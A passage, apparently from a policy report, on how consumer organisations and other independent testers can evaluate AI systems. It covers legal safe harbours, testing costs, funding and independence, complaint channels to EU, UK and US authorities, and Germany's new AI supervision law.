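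The suspension is temporary. Internet Cases reported that the court also declined, for now, to stop the government from using information disclosed in the lawsuit for immigration enforcement. Researchers who are not US citizens may therefore hesitate to give evidence about how the policy has affected them.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits or bans. Several already exist, but most were written for security research.

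| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice policy (2022) | Prosecution of good-faith security research | Lawsuits by companies, and most tests for bias or accuracy |
| US copyright exemption | Bypassing technical locks for good-faith security research | Bypassing locks to study other faults |
| OpenAI's safe harbour, as extended by March 2024 | Research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety | Possibly testers outside universities, since the scope is ambiguous |
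| EU code of practice | Evaluators of the most advanced models who meet its conditions | Most other AI systems, and the organisations that use them |

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two broader promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith testers under computer misuse or copyright law, and would waive any terms of service that forbade their research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it wrongly suspended. Both would cover every kind of flaw, including bias and misinformation.

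Testers would have to stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also have to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This delay makes sense for a prompt that produces instructions for a weapon, but a consumer organisation should not accept it for findings such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong registration deadline a month before an election.

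The most important condition for protecting testers is that the company does not have the final say on who acted in good faith. Under their policies in March 2024, Meta and Anthropic both kept that decision for themselves, so either could have withdrawn protection from a critic whose results it disliked.

Companies object that they can't easily tell testers from attackers, since both may ask a model for the same dangerous information. This is a weak objection to the legal safe harbour, because a court could examine the tester's conduct afterwards and attackers would get no protection. The objection has more force against the technical safe harbour, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block an account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. Companies could instead offer a transparent appeal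 after a suspension. Advance approval would be more reliable for testers, but small organisations without the right contacts might struggle to get it. A company that knows which accounts belong to testers could also treat them differently.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept all kinds of flaws and protect those who report them, and a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected. The centre matters because one flaw can affect models from several companies and the products built on them, although reporting a flaw doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

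All these proposals rely largely on AI developers' goodwill. They would do little for the German consumer organisation in the invented loan test, because it is testing a lender that may have made no promises to researchers. Only legislation could bind every bank, employer and landlord that uses AI. Consumer Reports recommends changing computer misuse, contract and copyright law, with safe harbours in particular cases. Longpre and colleagues say governments may also need to pass laws protecting testers from criminal liability, because a company cannot promise that prosecutors will not act. In some countries, for example, it can be a crime to make an image generator produce certain pictures, even to test its safeguards.

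If testers had to prove their good faith in court, they would need money for lawyers before a legal shield could protect them. A rule that lets judges dismiss weak claims early and makes the company pay the legal costs would probably help small organisations more than a broad principle they could enforce only after years of litigation.

### Precautions before a test

Testers can reduce most of these risks at the planning stage. They should save a dated copy of the terms of service and check each step of the test against it. If two methods answer the question equally well, they should choose the one that breaks fewer rules. For example, typing 200 questions by hand is tedious, but it avoids a dispute over scraping. If the test requires breaking a term, the organisation's management should make that decision with a lawyer and record why no other method would work.

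Staff should never test with their personal accounts, and the organisation should keep its test accounts separate from those it needs for other work. A false statement on a formal loan application can be a crime, so a consumer organisation using invented applications should stop at the preliminary eligibility check unless a lawyer has approved going further.

Data donation software should remove other people's names and pictures on the volunteer's device, before anything reaches the testers. An independent review of the code, like Mozilla's, is useful evidence if the company complains about privacy. The testers should publish totals and short examples, and restrict access to the raw files.

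Testers can reduce the risk of a defamation claim by reporting what they measured. "The checker approved 62% of applications with German names and 54% of otherwise identical ones with Turkish names" is much easier to defend than "this lender is racist". Giving the company a chance to reply also helps. Team members who are not US citizens should get immigration advice before travelling to the United States to present the results.

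Testers should arrange legal help before they contact the company. A university partner may have its own lawyers, and some law firms and free speech groups defend researchers without charge. Testers can also buy insurance against defamation claims, but an insurer may refuse to cover a dispute that has already begun.

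## Funding, computing power and independence

Most of the money for a test pays for people's time, especially time spent reading the system's answers. Lawyers and insurance are usually a small part of the cost, unless a company sues.

### What a test costs

Suppose a consumer organisation asks each of five chatbots 200 questions, ten times per question. The prices below are invented, but a test scored by hand will probably have a similar breakdown of costs.

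| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, analysis and writing | Two people for three months at €6,000 a month each | €36,000 |
| Scoring | 10,000 answers, two scorers, three minutes each, €40 an hour | €40,000 |
| Model queries | 10,000 answers at 2 cents each | €200 |
| Test accounts | Five subscriptions for three months at €20 a month, to check a sample in the apps | €300 |
| Legal advice | 20 hours at €250 | €5,000 |

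The total is €81,500, of which the queries make up less than 0.3%. The easiest way to save money is to ask each question three times instead of ten, which cuts the scoring cost to €12,000. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the organisation loses little, because it would still have the equivalent of 300 independent answers per chatbot instead of about 364.

Testing costs recur because developers update their models. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) put the average time between model releases at leading developers at about two months. Even with three repeats, scoring five chatbots again after every release would cost about €72,000 a year. An organisation that can't afford this has to choose what to test. According to the British government's AI Security Institute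 (UK AISI), France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test should inform.

Panels of real users have their own costs. The Instacart test got usable data from 193 of its 437 volunteers, so paying each volunteer €10 would have cost about €23 per volunteer with usable data.

Tests that need deep access to the most advanced models are much more expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of their four levels could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. Computing can be a large part of the cost. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free model time.

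### Where the money comes from

Consumer organisations such as Which? get most of their income from subscriptions. No tested company can cut off this income, but subscribers pay for advice they can use, and few of them will ever need to know whether a welfare office's software is fair. Which? also charges manufacturers to use its Best Buy logo in advertising. They pay only after the test, but an organisation that earned much of its income this way would have a reason to award the logo more often.

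Foundations can pay for work that has no paying readers. The newsroom The Markup started with $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. Donors also decide which risks get attention. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, invited proposals until April 2025 for testing AI capabilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, so a charity concerned about wrong answers on housing benefit would have needed another funder. Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

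Public grants can fill gaps in funding. Germany's product-testing foundation, Stiftung Warentest, takes no advertising and has received federal money since the 1960s. But a government can cut a grant and may be reluctant to fund tests of its own systems, such as algorithms used to detect welfare fraud.

Company support takes several forms. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum set up with philanthropic partners, gave 11 recipients more than $5 million. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It has also tested two DeepSeek models without the developer's involvement, so it can do some work without a company's consent.

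Free access also puts pressure on evaluators, though a softer kind than a fee does, because the company can decline to offer it next time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what these evaluators may publish.

Testers who depend on companies may also let those companies choose which results the public sees. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of a model on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a standard error of one point each, the highest score will be about two points too high on average.

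### Who controls the test

Two testers with the same budget can have very different amounts of freedom. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined this in African AI evaluation projects by asking four questions:

- Power: who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computing, data, funding and access to models?
- Access: on what terms do the testers get these resources, and for how long?
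- Adequacy: is the test rigorous enough, and does it suit the places where people will use the system?
- Independence: can the testers choose a target, run the test, publish the results and carry on without anyone's approval?

The researchers scored the two parts of the first question separately, as authority over the design and authority over the infrastructure. They counted a foundation grant as under the testers' control while it lasted, and company credits as only partly under their control, because the company can withdraw them.

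The search covered public documents on projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Forty-seven sources were assessed in detail, and twelve projects were included. Two of these projects, the Qhala critique and the Rwandan review, ran no models.

| Project | Subject | Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Independence of African testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test | Safety in ten languages | External | External | None |
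| Joint agent test | Fraud and phishing tasks from Kenya | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona | Fetal ultrasound software | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
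| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Qhala | Critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | AI in universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | African | African | High |
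| SAfriSenti | Sentiment of tweets in five languages | African | African | High |

The main finding is that testers who designed a test but did not control its infrastructure were at most partly independent. The Uhura team, for example, controlled the design of its benchmark, which it translated from two English ones. But it tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. Losing access would have ended the work. IrokoBench relied on five separate short-term sources of support. The company programmes that supported these projects did not renew automatically or disclose their rules on what researchers could publish.

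Projects did not need much money to be highly independent. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The South African team behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and used university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so hardware requirements do not explain why the African hospitals that supplied its scans had no part in the design or analysis.

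The finding is weaker than it sounds because it follows largely from the definitions. Adan and colleagues defined a project as partially independent if it controls its design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A project like Uhura therefore could not have scored "high", however freely its authors worked. The researchers concede that their definitions partly create the link, and because they have so few cases, they call it a documented pattern and not a statistical result. Their coding also seems inconsistent in places. AfroBench ran on company credits, which should count as partial control, but they coded its infrastructure as external, perhaps because international partners provided some of it. Its independence would have been rated partial either way.

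All twelve projects in the study depended on temporary resources, and none documented having the computing power to test the next model as well.

### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Lack of money might explain this, so Adan and colleagues also studied a mostly wealthy group, the ten members of the international network now called NAAIMES. They coded the members' roles in the network's three published joint testing exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

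| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Gave advice only | Did not take part |
| Japan | Role unknown | Helped to lead and ran models | Translated, scored and analysed |
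| Australia | Role unknown | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests and added measures |
| France | Role unknown | Supplied a benchmark | Added tasks and ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Role unknown | Translated, scored and analysed | Ran its own variations of the tests |
| EU AI Office | Role unknown | Gave advice only | Ran models |
| Canada | Role unknown | Translated, scored and analysed | Translated, scored and analysed |
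| Kenya | Role unknown | Scored and analysed | Added tasks, translated, scored and analysed |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's role in the design grew. In February 2025 its staff scored answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, while Singapore ran all the multilingual tests on its own platform. In July, Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation by AI agents. Singapore ran those tasks too, and supplied the scoring guides. Three other institutes that didn't lead the July exercise also contributed substantially to the design and ran models themselves.

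Kenyan staff co-authored both reports, but the documents give Kenya no right to rerun its own tasks, for example on a new model. Kenya might have to ask Singapore if it wanted to check whether a chatbot had become better at refusing to write phishing messages in Kiswahili.

Like Kenya, Canada never ran a model, so national income doesn't fully explain which countries did. Both may have preferred to concentrate on translation and analysis.

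The exercises also showed why it matters who controls the scoring. AI models can score answers far more cheaply than people, which would remove one of the largest items in the hypothetical budget. But in the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Testers who use automated scoring need speakers of each language to check a sample of the scores, and the authority to change the scorer if it fails.

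All of this evidence comes from documents, mostly written by the institutions in charge, so Kenya may have run models even where a report records no runs. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so the other members' roles are unknown. Contracts between testers and companies are confidential. The twelve African projects are those with enough public documentation, which may make them unusual. Three researchers coded every case separately and then settled their differences by discussion, but they did not publish how often they had disagreed. They plan interviews, which could show whether Kenya wanted to run the models but could not.

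### The AEF-1 standard

Adan and colleagues compared the African projects with AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations that Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. It sets minimum conditions in four areas:

- Access: testers can at least send the model any queries they like, and ideally can also inspect its internals.
- Resources: they have enough time, and enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
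- Freedom of analysis: they decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- Transparency: they are open about their methods.

Under its conflict-of-interest rule, evaluators must also stay out of an assessment if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company.

The forum's eight founding members are METR, Transluce, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs, all in the United States or the United Kingdom. METR staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The founding members are the natural first adopters of the standard, but membership does not prove that a particular evaluation met its conditions. METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably not meet those on access, time and control over publication.

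Adan and colleagues could compare eight African evaluations with AEF-1. None documented all of the standard's conditions, though the researchers add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also object that most of the standard's drafters already had good infrastructure. Under the standard, a consumer organisation that tests a public chatbot has complete freedom of analysis and can ask whatever it likes, unlike many invited evaluators, but the company can close its account the next day.

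### Paying testers without tying them to companies

A levy would make AI companies pay for testing without letting them choose the tester. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, about $10 million to $50 million a year at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate those who work with a single company.

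One contribution of $10 million would pay for about a hundred tests like the one in the invented budget. But the plan depends on companies volunteering, and a company that dislikes the results could leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

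Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that compels companies to pay into a fund for assessments. They model this on the fees that listed American companies pay for the oversight of auditors, and those that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the review of their medicines. Assessors would bid for the work by submitting a written plan. The administrator would compare prices only among adequate bids, and would pay assessors when they reached agreed stages, whatever they found. A protected reserve would pay for retests, which neither the companies nor the original assessors could veto.

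This is the stronger design, and the trial of environmental auditors paid from a common pool supports the basic idea. The trial also assigned auditors at random, so an AI fund that let companies influence the choice of auditor might not bring the same benefit. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on payment models too limited to recommend one, but they see promise in insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, an insurer has little reason to pay for tests for errors that never lead to a claim, such as a chatbot giving a voter the wrong deadline.

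Both levy proposals would fund approved assessors who work with the company's cooperation. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security, which would exclude most consumer organisations and newsrooms. The simplest remedy would be to reserve a fixed share of the levy for civil society bodies that choose their own targets, with a grant committee that gives no vote to companies or ministries. In their joint statement *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics ask for something similar, namely funding for non-profit auditors that doesn't depend on demand from platforms.

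Shared public computing is also popular. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, supported giving outside evaluators more computing power and data, partly through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme then in its pilot phase. This would help academics who study the internals of open-weight models, but it would help much less with testing ChatGPT or a bank's loan checker, which run on computers the programme doesn't control. NIST (2026) has started a secure test environment with data that developers have not seen, but it covers only models that someone volunteers.

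For closed products, a public body could instead buy queries at the normal price and pass them on to testers. Testers would no longer need to ask a company for credits to test its model, and the company would find it harder to tell who was sending the queries. The provider's terms would have to allow this, and the public body would have to be barred from withdrawing the queries over a result it disliked.

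## Taking findings to an authority and working with it

A tester with a sound result has to decide whom to tell first: the company, an authority or the public.

Telling the company about a fault is often the quickest way to get it fixed, and the company may point out a mistake in the test. Telling the company is also the safest choice when publication could help attackers. But a company that knows the test questions can correct only the answers to those questions, or change the system so that nobody can repeat the test. A long warning also gives the company time to ask a court to stop publication, as Volkswagen did over the anti-theft system in its cars.

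An authority that learns of the findings before the company does can demand the company's records before anyone there has a reason to delete them. In the invented loan test, the lender's files would show how the checker treated real applicants. The main drawback is delay. According to *Strenghtening the Coordinated Enforcement of Consumer Protection Rules* (2022) by BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, some infringements last only a few weeks, while authorities take months or years to react and may by then consider the matter over. The paper is about consumer law in general, but the problem is probably worse for AI products that change every few weeks.

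Publishing a finding warns users immediately, and other people may come forward with similar cases. But if the test was wrong, the tester has to correct the finding in public. The company also learns of the finding at the same time as the authority.

For most findings, a sensible order is to save the evidence, send it to the authority in confidence, give the company a week or two to reply, and then publish. The tester should tell the authority the publication date at the start. Otherwise, the tester may feel obliged to wait for a decision that takes years. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong registration deadline just before an election, all of this should happen within a day or so.

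### The formal channels

Anyone can write to an authority, but the formal channels differ in who may use them and whether the authority has to answer.

| Channel | Who may use it | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | Take it into account; no deadline for a reply |
| Digital Services Act complaint | Users of the service, and non-profit bodies acting for them | Assess it, pass it on where appropriate and give information about its status |
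| Data protection complaint | People whose data a company uses, and non-profit bodies acting for them | Investigate as far as appropriate and report progress or the outcome within three months |
| EU consumer alert | Consumer organisations and other bodies with official permission | Nothing specific |
| UK super-complaint | Consumer bodies that the government has approved | Respond with reasons within 90 days |
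| US Federal Trade Commission: request for an investigation | Anyone | Nothing specific |
| US Federal Trade Commission: petition for a rule | Anyone | Decide on it and briefly explain any refusal; no fixed deadline |

Only the British and data protection channels require the authority to answer by a fixed deadline. But a data protection authority can meet its deadline by reporting progress without making a decision, and the British authority can reply that it will take no action.

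Almost anyone can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, including a newsroom or charity that has only tested a system and suffered no harm from it. Until December 2027, complaints about hiring or credit software can't rely on the Act's high-risk rules and have to concern something else in it, such as a banned practice or the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. For general-purpose models, the Act gives a formal right to complain to the AI Office only to companies that build products on them.

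The Digital Services Act has become more useful to chatbot testers now that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine. Users can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country, and that coordinator may forward the complaint to the one in the country where the company is established. An organisation that tests the service through its own account is probably a user in this sense.

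An invented loan applicant has no personal data, so the German consumer organisation would need a real applicant to authorise its complaint under data protection law. EU law allows countries to let associations complain without this authorisation, but not all of them do. If the authority neither handles the complaint nor reports on it within three months, the complainant can go to court.

Consumer alerts go to the Consumer Protection Cooperation network, through which the European Commission and national consumer authorities coordinate cases that affect several countries. An alert about an AI product has to rely on one of the laws that the network enforces, such as the ban on misleading commercial practices. By the end of 2022, BEUC had sent four alerts, about airlines, TikTok, Nintendo and WhatsApp. The network informally updated BEUC on all four, but it had no duty to act on them or to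 say whether it had taken them up.

This had not changed by June 2026, when Euroconsumers, a group of national consumer organisations, raised the same complaint in its *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026). The group added that others could exploit the lack of feedback to obstruct private lawsuits. For example, a company might ask a court to wait for the authorities while the organisation suing it can't find out whether they are acting.

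BEUC wants an "EU super-complaint", with a deadline for telling organisations what the network intends to do. This would add to the authorities' work. EuroCommerce (2026), a retail trade association, cites a 2024 Commission report that found them increasingly overwhelmed by the number of alerts. They should therefore not have to investigate every alert, but they should still send a short reply with reasons, which takes far less time than an investigation. According to EuroCommerce, the Commission had committed to proposing new rules for the network in the last quarter of 2026.

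The British super-complaint gets the firmest response but suits few findings. It must concern a feature of a market that significantly harms consumers, and only approved bodies such as Which? can make one. A mistake about refunds might qualify if all the leading shopping assistants made it, but probably not if only one chatbot did.

In the United States, people use "petition" for two different requests. In a request for an investigation, a group names a company and asks the Federal Trade Commission to examine it, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center did with HireVue. The commission usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the group may hear nothing for years. A petition for rulemaking is a request for a general rule and is of little use against a single faulty product.

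### What a usable file contains

Whichever channel the testers choose, an official will have to understand the finding, check it and explain it to a lawyer. A press release or newspaper article leaves out too much for that. The file should include:

- a one-page summary that names the company, the product and the suspected breach, and states what the testers want the authority to do
- the legal rule at issue, with an explanation of how the evidence meets each part of it
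- the raw logs of every prompt and answer, including the answers that were fine, with the date, version and settings of each
- the method, including any dated plan, the scoring rules and all the comparisons the testers made
- instructions and any code, so that an official can repeat the test without the testers' help
- the company's reply, if there is one, and the weaknesses the testers know about
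- contact details for people the system has really affected, if they agree
- a list of anything the authority should not pass on to the company, such as volunteers' names

Logs are easy to alter, so testers need a way to prove that theirs are unchanged. A simple way is to use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character in the file changes the code. Testers who email the hash to the authority or their lawyer on the day of the test can later show that the log hasn't changed since then. The hash can't prove that the chatbot gave the answers in the log, so a screen recording or a second witness is still useful.

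Testers probably neglect the legal rule more often than any other part of the file, because a test can prove that an answer is false without proving that it is illegal. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells passengers they can't have a refund they are entitled to. EU law prohibits traders from misleading consumers in a way that is likely to affect a decision about a product, including a decision not to claim a refund. The logs prove that the answer was false, but testers also have to explain in the file why an average passenger would believe the chatbot and give up the claim.

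If Copilot gives the same wrong answer, the facts are similar but the legal case is harder. The law covers what a trader does in connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Microsoft's lawyers could argue that an answer about another company's flights falls outside it. Testers don't have to settle this question, but they should point it out to the authority.

It also helps to keep some test cases unpublished and give them only to the authority. If the company later announces a fix, officials can use these cases to check whether the company corrected the fault or only the published examples.

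### Why authorities gather their own evidence

EU product law allows market surveillance authorities to use almost any information as evidence, including a charity's test. But they usually need evidence of their own before penalising a company.

One reason for an authority to repeat a test itself is that it has to prove its case, in court if necessary, against a company that can challenge every step. The company may argue that the testers altered the logs, provoked the system or used a version that no longer exists. Officials who have repeated the test can answer from their own knowledge, while officials who have only read the file depend on the testers as witnesses.

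The other reason is that an outside test can't supply much of the information a penalty depends on. Under the AI Act, an authority that sets a fine has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The 500 pairs of invented loan applications would show that the checker treated two names differently during the test, but not how many real applicants it rejected, when the problem began or whether the lender's staff knew about it. That information is in the lender's records, and only an authority or a court can compel the lender to hand them over.

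Testers therefore have good reason to contact the authority while a test is still running, when officials may be able to repeat it on the same version of the system. If they wait for the final report, that version may be gone, and the testers' logs could be the only record of how it behaved. ECC-Net (2026), the network of European Consumer Centres, which advise people on cross-border purchases, listed difficulty obtaining and preserving digital evidence among the obstacles to enforcement.

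The company also has a right to see the evidence against it and respond. Testers should assume that the company's lawyers will eventually read most of the file, including any careless remarks about the company in the notes.

### Involvement after the first complaint

Under the current EU consumer rules, authorities may consult consumer organisations about a company's commitments, but they don't have to. BEUC gives the example of its alert about TikTok, which offered commitments to settle the case. BEUC believes these commitments did not fully address its concerns, and that it could have pointed this out if the network of authorities had consulted it.

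Competition law goes further by letting consumer organisations apply to take part in the Commission's cases if they show a sufficient interest, and BEUC has done so several times. BEUC would like a similar right to be heard in consumer cases. Even with that right, testers would only be giving an opinion to the authority, which would still decide the case.

BEUC, its members, the network and the Commission agreed on some improvements at a workshop in autumn 2022. An organisation could present its alert and evidence directly to the network at a meeting similar to a hearing, and the two sides would meet every year to discuss priorities. Some countries have gone further with written agreements, such as the one between the Dutch consumer authority and the consumer organisation Consumentenbond.

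The EU arrangement depends on goodwill, and consumer groups evidently want a firmer one. *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation for better enforcement* (BEUC and ECC-Net, June 2026) called the coming revision of the rules the perfect opportunity to give cooperation more structure.

### Germany's complaints office and advisory council

When Germany set up its AI supervision, it had to decide how much of this to write into law. The main consumer federation, vzbv, wanted civil society to have a permanent place. Its *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (October 2025) asked for an AI advisory council and a single complaints portal. Miika Blinn of vzbv explained both demands in more detail in a statement with the same title, written for a parliamentary hearing in March 2026.

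The council that Blinn (2026) proposed would have 16 members: eight from civil society, four scientists and four from business associations. Individual companies could not join. The council would meet at least once a quarter, normally in public. The authorities would have to tell it about their work on request, without revealing trade secrets. Germany already has a similar council for the supervision of online platforms.

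Blinn argued that the government's bill left it to authorities to decide whether to consult outside experts, so nobody would raise problems that the authorities had not noticed themselves. Companies, meanwhile, would meet officials regularly, for instance in "sandboxes", where they try out AI systems under supervision. This is a sound argument for a council, but the proposed one would advise on general questions and could not make an authority take up a particular test.

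The bill made the Federal Network Agency the central office for complaints, but several other authorities also supervise AI. To prevent what vzbv called ping-pong between authorities, Blinn wanted people to be able to deal with all of them through the agency's portal, even after the agency had forwarded their complaint.

The final law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), gave vzbv part of what it wanted.

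| What vzbv asked for | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| An advisory council with a right to information | No council, but a centre at the agency must ensure "appropriate, transparent and regular" involvement of civil society, unions, business, researchers and the federal states |
| A complaints system that is easy to use | Included |
| One portal for all contact, even after the agency forwards a complaint | The agency must say which AI supervisor now has the complaint, but later contact can take any form |
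| Practical help for people who want to complain | No specific duty |

The same centre is to support the other authorities with technical expertise. When the wording on involvement was still a proposal, Blinn pointed out that one hearing a year might count as "regular".

The ministry's first draft required the complaints system to be easy to use, the government's bill reduced this to a technical accessibility standard, and the Bundestag's digital committee restored the requirement in June 2026. The committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), also records a Green motion for an advisory council with its own budget, binding deadlines for complaints and regular analysis of complaints for patterns. The governing parties and the AfD voted the motion down.

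Instead of a council, the digital committee will consult civil society, researchers, business and officials every six months, under a resolution the Bundestag (2026) passed with the law. That gives testers a chance to influence members of parliament, who can change the law or question ministers, but it is a poor substitute for regular contact with the officials who choose which systems to inspect. The committee also added two reviews of the new structure. The second, due within three years, must consider the views of consumer organisations.

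Suppose the German consumer organisation complains about the loan checker in 2028, when the high-risk rules for credit apply. It can send the complaint to the Federal Network Agency, which will forward it to the financial regulator BaFin if a bank that BaFin supervises runs the checker. The agency must tell the organisation that it has forwarded the complaint. After that, the organisation will deal with BaFin, possibly by letter, and the law sets no deadline for BaFin to respond. If the organisation complained about an online platform instead, the agency would remain its contact throughout the case.

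The central office still has an advantage. An organisation doesn't need to know which authority is responsible, because an authority that receives a complaint by mistake must pass it to the agency. Authorities must also send the agency copies of the complaints they keep. The agency could therefore notice that ten complaints from different places concern the same software, although the law doesn't require it to look for such patterns or publish them.

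### The UK proposals on shared evidence and accreditation

In 2022, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, published a paper on auditing algorithms. The paper suggested that regulators could set up secure ways, such as a confidential database, for auditors, the public and civil society to share evidence with them. It also suggested that regulators could accredit auditors, officially recognising them as competent. The DRCF then published a summary of the 31 responses to the paper, which came from individuals and from organisations including Meta, Microsoft, Which? and the Trades Union Congress.

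Some respondents welcomed the database, but many objected that it could leak personal data or commercial secrets, and that sharing information carelessly could damage relations between regulators and industry. The summary doesn't show which respondents took which side. As with publication, the risk to commercial secrets is serious mainly when auditors have seen internal documents. Donated data can be very sensitive, but a secure channel would be safer for a charity than having to email the data to an official.

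The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute, wanted regulators to share information as well as receive it. Its *Response to the Digital Regulation Consultation Forum consultation on algorithmic auditing* (2022) proposed that regulators tell trusted partner organisations what they know about algorithmic harms and weaknesses in audits. Testers would then waste less effort on questions that a regulator had already answered. However, the regulator would decide whom to trust, and might leave out an organisation that had just criticised it.

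Accreditation was more popular. Respondents thought it would increase confidence in audits, though several warned it could be expensive for regulators and burdensome for auditing firms. The Institute for the Future of Work supported accreditation but thought organisations that offer only simple bias audits were not qualified enough, because it believed auditors should also assess a system's wider effects.

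That standard might suit the private auditing firms that the DRCF's paper focused on, but it would suit civil society less well. A charity that knows housing benefit thoroughly could fail a broad test of competence and still be right about a chatbot's errors. Authorities could reasonably use accreditation to decide whose files to read first, but they should continue to accept good evidence from anyone.

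The EU already has something similar for illegal content. Under the Digital Services Act, a coordinator can make an organisation a "trusted flagger", and platforms must then give its reports priority. The coordinator can withdraw the status if the organisation no longer meets the conditions, for instance if its reports are often inaccurate. This is a sensible protection against false alarms, but it gives an organisation that relies on the status a reason to stay on good terms with the coordinator.

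### Commissioned tests, joint tests and independence

Authorities can also pay outsiders to test for them. The German law allows market surveillance authorities to bring in outside helpers, particularly for technical work. A university laboratory or a consumer organisation with the right skills could therefore examine a system using data that it could not obtain on its own.

When a civil society organisation helps an authority test an AI system, the authority chooses the target and usually controls the results. The organisation would have to keep the company's secrets, and might struggle to publish its own test of the same system later, because the company could accuse it of using confidential information. An organisation that both helps authorities and publishes its own tests should assign the two kinds of work to different staff and keep the records separate.

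In a joint test, the civil society organisation and the authority each contribute what the other lacks. The American housing audits of the 1970s worked roughly this way. For the loan checker, the consumer organisation could design the matched applications while the authority obtained the lender's records and compared them with the applications. The authority would get first-hand evidence, and the organisation might learn why the checker treated the names differently. But the company could argue that the authority had taken sides before hearing its defence, particularly if the organisation was campaigning against the company. The authority should therefore decide alone whether the law was broken.

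A seat on an advisory council threatens independence less, especially if the council publishes its papers. The main burden is time, which a charity with three employees may not have, so the seats can easily go to the largest organisations. Members also get to know the officials personally and may become reluctant to criticise them in public.

The risk is greatest when the government itself uses the AI. A group that receives much of its income from commissioned tests, or needs an authority to renew its accreditation, may hesitate to investigate an algorithm that a ministry uses to look for benefit fraud, even if officials make no threats.

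Testers can limit the damage by putting the terms in writing. The agreement should let them choose their other targets and publish their own findings by a fixed date, even if the authority's case is still open. They should also publish the agreement and disclose any payment. If an authority refuses these terms, the testers are probably better off submitting an ordinary complaint and publishing when they are ready.

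## The legal powers authorities have to test AI

Authorities can compel a company to hand over its records. Their further powers depend on the product, the kind of authority and, in the EU, the date.

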